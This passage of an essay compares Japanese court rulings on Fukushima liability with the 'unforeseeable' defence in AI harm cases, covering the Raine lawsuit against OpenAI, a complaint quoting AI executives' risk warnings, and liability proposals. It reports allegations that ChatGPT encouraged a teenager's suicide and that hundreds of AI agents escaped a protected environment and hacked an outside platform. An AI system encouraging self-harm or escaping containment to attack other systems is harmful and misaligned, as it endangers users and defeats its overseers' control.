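Less than four weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Tokyo District Court reached the opposite conclusion in the shareholders' case. It ordered four former executives, Sakae Muto, former president Masataka Shimizu, Tsunehisa Katsumata and Ichirō Takekuro, to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen (roughly $97 billion at the time). Of this, 7.083 trillion was for compensating victims, 4.623 trillion for decontamination and 1.615 trillion for dealing with the wrecked reactors and contaminated water.

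The judges found that the executives could have recognised the danger and had a duty to order precautions quickly. They accepted that making the buildings and equipment rooms watertight would very probably have prevented the accident. They found that a fifth executive had also failed in his duty, but he had joined the board only in 2010, and they were not satisfied that an order from him would have come in time.

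### Foresight strong enough to justify a shutdown

The executives did better in the later rulings because judges began to ask whether the executives had known enough to justify closing the plant, which was harder to prove.

The criminal case concerned 44 deaths, mostly of people who endured long evacuations, and 13 injuries. The prosecuting lawyers could not prove that TEPCO would have finished any building work in time, so they argued that it should have stopped the reactors until the work was done. This made it easier to show that the accident was preventable, but harder to show that it was foreseeable enough to justify a shutdown. The trial and appeal judges held that such a drastic step required a realistic possibility of a wave above ground level, and that the Long-Term Evaluation did not establish one.

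On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro. Katsumata had died the previous October. The court noted that the Long-Term Evaluation gave little positive evidence for treating the whole trench alike, that the headquarters had rated its confidence in it as low, and that other public bodies had not fully adopted it. Unlike the 2022 ruling, this one was about foreseeability. But the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and the Supreme Court considered only whether the lower courts' view of the evidence was unreasonable.

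Kusano sat on this case too, and thought the prosecution had chosen the wrong charge. In his opinion, TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 calculation to the government promptly, but took more than two years and ten months to do so. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and could not restart until they met the safety standards. If TEPCO had reported at once and the minister had ordered new defences, all four reactors on the lower ground might have been shut down when the tsunami came. Kusano admitted that the minister might not have given the order. Still, under his approach the argument about sea walls would not matter, and the executives would have needed only to pass on what they had been told.

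In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the 13 trillion yen order, and the shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court. The High Court agreed with the shareholders that they did not have to show that the executives could have foreseen a wave as large as the one in 2011. It was enough that the executives could have foreseen any wave slightly above the 10-metre ground. The difference in size that had decided the state's case therefore did not help the executives.

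The executives won because the judges decided that the only adequate order would have been to shut down the reactors. They reasoned that if a wave above ground level might come at any time, keeping the reactors running during years of building work would have meant accepting the risk of a meltdown. The executives would also have had to close a second plant nearby, and the two plants supplied about 23% of the region's electricity. Nuclear fuel cost at most 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, while fuel for thermal power stations cost at least 6.9 yen. To justify the shutdown, the executives would have needed evidence that could persuade people who cared about electricity bills as well as people who feared an accident.

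The High Court did not think they had it. The expert panel's records showed that its chairman had placed the doubtful 1611 earthquake off the northern coast partly to avoid weakening the warning. None of the academics, regulators or other companies that heard about Muto's decision to consult the civil engineers' society had objected. According to the judges, even TEPCO's specialists planned defences because they expected NISA's reviewers to insist on them, and did not believe that a wave was likely to come soon.

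The judges also cited the surveys behind TEPCO's frequency estimates. In 2008, eight seismologists gave an average weight of about 0.33 to the view that tsunami earthquakes happen only where history records them. The High Court rightly took this as a sign of serious disagreement, but it was a poor reason for a nuclear plant to wait, because the seismologists gave twice as much weight to the view that these earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. Over two-fifths of that weight, however, was for a version in which the earthquakes would be weaker in the south.

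The ruling's weak point is that it applies one standard of evidence to every precaution. A company ought to need far less evidence to seal some doors than to close two power stations. The High Court rejected sealing the buildings as a separate measure, reasoning that nobody in 2008 would have planned for a wave several metres above the ground without also building a wall, and that the reactors would have had to stop during the work anyway. Yet it also described how the owner of Tokai-2 had carried out waterproofing without being convinced that a large wave was coming. The judges considered that work inadequate, but it shows that a company had options between shutting down and doing nothing.

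The High Court did not want its standard to protect future executives, so it said courts should now accept less specific foresight and hold the directors of nuclear companies to a stricter duty.

### Why TEPCO paid anyway

None of this decided whether the victims would receive compensation, because Japan's nuclear damage law imposes strict liability. A plant's operator must pay for the harm from an accident even if it was not at fault and could not have foreseen it. Kanno explained that the drafters had in mind how hard negligence can be to prove. He thought the state should bear even more of the burden than the companies, also regardless of fault, because it had promoted nuclear power.

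The law exempts the operator when an exceptionally large natural disaster causes the damage, but the government did not apply this exemption in 2011, despite the size of the earthquake. By the end of September 2021 TEPCO had agreed to pay victims about 7.1 trillion yen, nearly sixty times the 120 billion yen of cover that the law required for each site. It could pay only because the state had provided the money, which came to about 10 trillion yen by the time of the 2022 ruling.

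## "Nobody could have predicted it" as a defence of AI failures

### Who compares Fukushima with AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit comparison in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They list Fukushima Daiichi with Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the space shuttle Challenger as disasters that people wrongly think of as freak accidents. They argue that people knew about the hazards in advance but did not act, for organisational, political and economic reasons, and that AI companies are now repeating the same mistakes.

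They do not go on to analyse Fukushima, and most of their evidence comes from other disasters. The closest parallel to TEPCO is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, then changed the assumptions in its model in response. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. One of their AI examples is an American healthcare model that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past treatment to measure how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed this problem, which anyone who studied health spending could have pointed out.

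Parts of the paper would help a company defending itself. Kroll and his co-authors also hold that unforeseen interactions can cause accidents even when every component works, and that designers who had foreseen such behaviour would probably have changed the system. For this to be consistent with their claim that the hazards were known, people must be able to know a type of danger without knowing how it will come about. TEPCO's engineers had this kind of knowledge in 2006, when they worked out what water above ground level would do without knowing which earthquake might bring it.

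Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy pair Fukushima and AI more directly in *Warnings* (2017), a book about experts whose accurate predictions went unheeded. Their Fukushima chapter is about Yukinobu Okamura, who challenged NISA's advisers over the Jōgan tsunami. The second half of the book covers warnings that might still come true, including one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. The pairing makes warnings look more reliable than they are, because Clarke and Eddy picked the experts in the first half knowing that they had been right. Yudkowsky also has no evidence comparable to the layers of sand that supported Okamura's warning.

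None of these writers applies the word sōteigai to AI. But like TEPCO's critics, they suspect that when a failure is called "unforeseeable", someone often did foresee it and the people in charge didn't listen.

### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argued that his death was the predictable result of design choices, not an "unforeseen edge case". They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, and that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

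In its answer of 25 November, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that if anything could be called a cause of the death, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The company was pleading that Adam's behaviour was unforeseeable, not the chatbot's.

The phrase is easy to overinterpret, because defendants commonly list every defence they might want later. This one also has a specific use in California, where misuse completely excuses a manufacturer only if it was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable. OpenAI's main argument was about causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, pointing out that Adam had described years of suicidal thoughts before he ever used it, and that the chatbot had told him more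 than 100 times to seek help. A court could accept this argument without deciding what OpenAI should have foreseen, much as Japan's Supreme Court cleared the state.

As a claim about foresight, though, "unforeseeable use" is weak, and the rest of OpenAI's answer weakens it further. The company argued that Adam had broken its rules, which forbade using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, or without a parent's consent, according to Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death*. Companies do not usually forbid things they cannot imagine anyone doing. OpenAI had also built a system to detect talk of suicide and had trained the chatbot to refer people for help. Its list puts "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use" side by side as if they were much the same, which is the confusion that made sōteigai notorious. Like a design basis, terms of service record what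 a company has agreed to take responsibility for, not what it could have expected.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It could argue, with a better case, that it could not have known how far they would deteriorate over months of use. That would at least be a claim about its own product, and a court could test it by asking whether anyone at the company had tried very long conversations before release.

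Kinoshita's five situations help sort out the competing accounts. Taken literally, OpenAI's phrase classes the death with the meteorite or with dangers that nobody notices, and the company's own rules make both implausible. The idea that some teenagers using a popular chatbot would be suicidal was hardly a minority theory either. The parents allege a knowing trade-off, in which OpenAI accepted the danger to get the product it wanted. If the company sincerely believed that its referrals and filters would be enough, the death belongs under overconfidence. Only internal records could show which of these happened, and TEPCO's took six years or more to come out.

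The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and accused the company of ignoring the facts the family had put forward. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described bereaved families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits.

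Blaming the user is an old defence, which Kroll and colleagues trace to factory owners who blamed injured workers for misusing machines. They describe how an Uber test car failed to recognise a cyclist in 2018 and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch for such mistakes. Kroll's team borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they could barely control. Users' mistakes matter, but a company that can predict them has to allow for them in its design.

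### What AI leaders have predicted themselves

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition, alleging that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

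Much of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the defendants' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They note that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. They also cite Anthropic's November filing to sell shares, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

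TEPCO did nearly the opposite, reassuring the public and keeping its worst tsunami estimate to itself. After a catastrophe, AI executives would find it very hard to claim that they had never considered the possibility.

The quotations are uneven evidence, however. Altman's remark sounds like a joke. Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so the passage about insurance is partly a formality, though an unusually frank one. Amodei's 25% estimate is not tied to a particular failure, system or date. It is closer to knowing that Japan has tsunamis than to knowing that one could reach 15.7 metres at a particular plant. This is enough for the plaintiffs to ask for an injunction against future harm, but a family seeking damages for a particular death would need something more precise.

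The incidents in the complaint are more useful for that purpose. According to the plaintiffs, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The plaintiffs add that several companies went on to investigate thousands of similar events. No developer can now reasonably claim that an agent leaving its test environment and attacking an outside system is unforeseeable, whatever one thinks of the predictions about extinction. Like the 2006 flooding study, the July incident showed what can happen, even if people disagree about how often it will.

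Kroll and colleagues would accept the incidents as evidence, but not the predictions. They reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself, and think that worrying about hypothetical future systems distracts from the harm existing ones are doing. So the researchers who make the Fukushima comparison and the campaigners who quote the industry's warnings disagree about which warnings people should heed.

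### Why the comparison may be unfair

That disagreement makes it harder to use Fukushima against AI companies. People have predicted that AI will cause mass unemployment, engineered plagues or the end of humanity, and others have predicted that nothing much will happen. After almost any failure, someone will be able to produce a forecast of it. If one such forecast were enough to make a failure foreseeable, almost every failure would count as foreseeable.

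TEPCO's 2008 calculation was far more specific than most AI warnings. It gave a height and a place, so the company's engineers could start planning a wall from it. Few AI warnings tell a developer what to build. One could discount them for uncertainty, as a planner might have discounted the Long-Term Evaluation. Someone who gave Amodei's 25% only a one-in-ten chance of being right would still have a 2.5% chance of things going very badly, which no nuclear regulator would tolerate. But the Long-Term Evaluation was based on a count of past earthquakes, though a short one, and nobody has a count of past AI catastrophes. The 2.5% figure is therefore a reason to take the subject seriously, but not much more than that.

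AI systems can also surprise their developers. Yuri Nakao (2025), in *Accountability of Generative AI*, points out that even experts cannot fully trace why a generative model produces a particular output, so its developers cannot guarantee what it will do. Nakao suggests that, if this is unavoidable, we could think of the technology as "artificially created nature". It seems a company could then excuse a bad output by blaming nature, as TEPCO blamed the tsunami.

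Nakao draws the opposite conclusion. We do not fully understand many natural processes that we use, and we handle the danger with the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures before the science is settled. This can mean shutting down a chemical plant when people nearby fall ill, even if nobody has proved the cause. It also means keeping new medicines off the market until trials show they are safe. Nakao thinks society has not yet agreed which standard suits generative AI, and wants ordinary citizens to help decide. Justice Miura reasoned similarly about the tsunami when he held that the minister could not wait for scientists to agree.

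Unlike TEPCO, which could not run the earthquake in advance, an AI developer can put a model through millions of trial conversations. It can also retrain the model, delay its release or withdraw it. Testing will never cover everything that users might do, so some failures will be genuine surprises. But a developer that says it could not have foreseen a failure should have to show what it tested.

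### Rane's foreseeability paradox

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Sunayana Rane argues that the law should not expect ordinary users to foresee harmful AI behaviour. People predict each other's behaviour fairly well because they share biology, upbringing and much of their culture. They apply the same instincts to AI systems, which imitate human conversation convincingly but go wrong in unfamiliar ways. The paradox is that the systems' creators could foresee much more of the harmful behaviour, given enough time and resources for testing, but have the least incentive to look for it.

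An AI developer that tests thoroughly creates a record that a plaintiff can later use to prove what it knew. In principle, a defendant can also be liable for risks it should have known about, so ignorance is no advantage. But in practice a jury will find an internal email much easier to understand than an argument about tests that nobody ran. TEPCO's managers had a similar reason not to look for risks, since they feared lawsuits and shutdowns.

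Rane proposes that regulators require testing and make companies publish the results. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously hurt someone. A company could rebut these presumptions by, for instance, publishing a full analysis of the model's behaviour or having independent testers try it on a representative sample of real uses. Moving the model to a different use would require another review. Courts would also ask whether a human could override the system. Justice Kusano took a much narrower but somewhat similar approach to TEPCO. He thought the company's basic duty was to hand over the calculation it already had.

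Rane writes that the jury in a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash was unconvinced by Tesla's argument that the driver should have been paying attention. This example supports Rane's case less than it appears to, because the jurors assigned the driver two-thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one-third. They still made the company pay because a driver who relies too much on Autopilot is a foreseeable problem.

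Rane holds that creators know to expect the unexpected from AI. But if that is enough to make a harm foreseeable, then every harm is foreseeable, and the test no longer separates careless companies from careful ones. The proposal works better as a rule about effort, under which a company can plead that it did not foresee a harm only if it made a serious attempt to do so.

### Rules that limit the defence

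California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out one version of the excuse. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that the user was to blame. AB 316 would therefore do little to weaken the defence that OpenAI pleaded against the Raines.

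The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This unforeseeability defence is strict, because courts must consider the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not just what the company knew. The relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that keeps updating a model cannot rely on what was known at launch. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it in the public interest.

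How this would apply to AI depends on what counts as a discoverable defect. If a researcher has published a way to make similar models misbehave, the defence should fail. The answer is less clear if a fault would have appeared only after a billion test conversations, because the method for finding it existed but nobody could have afforded to use it.

Strict liability modelled on nuclear law would make foreseeability irrelevant to compensation, as it did for TEPCO's victims. Cristian Trout (2024) proposes this in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer of the most advanced models would pay regardless of fault, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, so victims would not have to work out whom to sue. In return, the law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance. Trout expects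 insurers to study the risks and press developers to reduce them. This remains a proposal, and it would not have helped the Raines, because the death of one teenager is not a catastrophe as the proposal uses the term.

TEPCO could compensate its victims only with the state's help, and Anthropic's warning about the insurance industry suggests that an AI developer could end up in the same position after a large accident. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Developers would then pay for the danger before a catastrophe, while they still had the money. But judges and juries would have to estimate how bad the accident might have been, which brings back much of the argument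 about forecasts that strict liability was meant to avoid.
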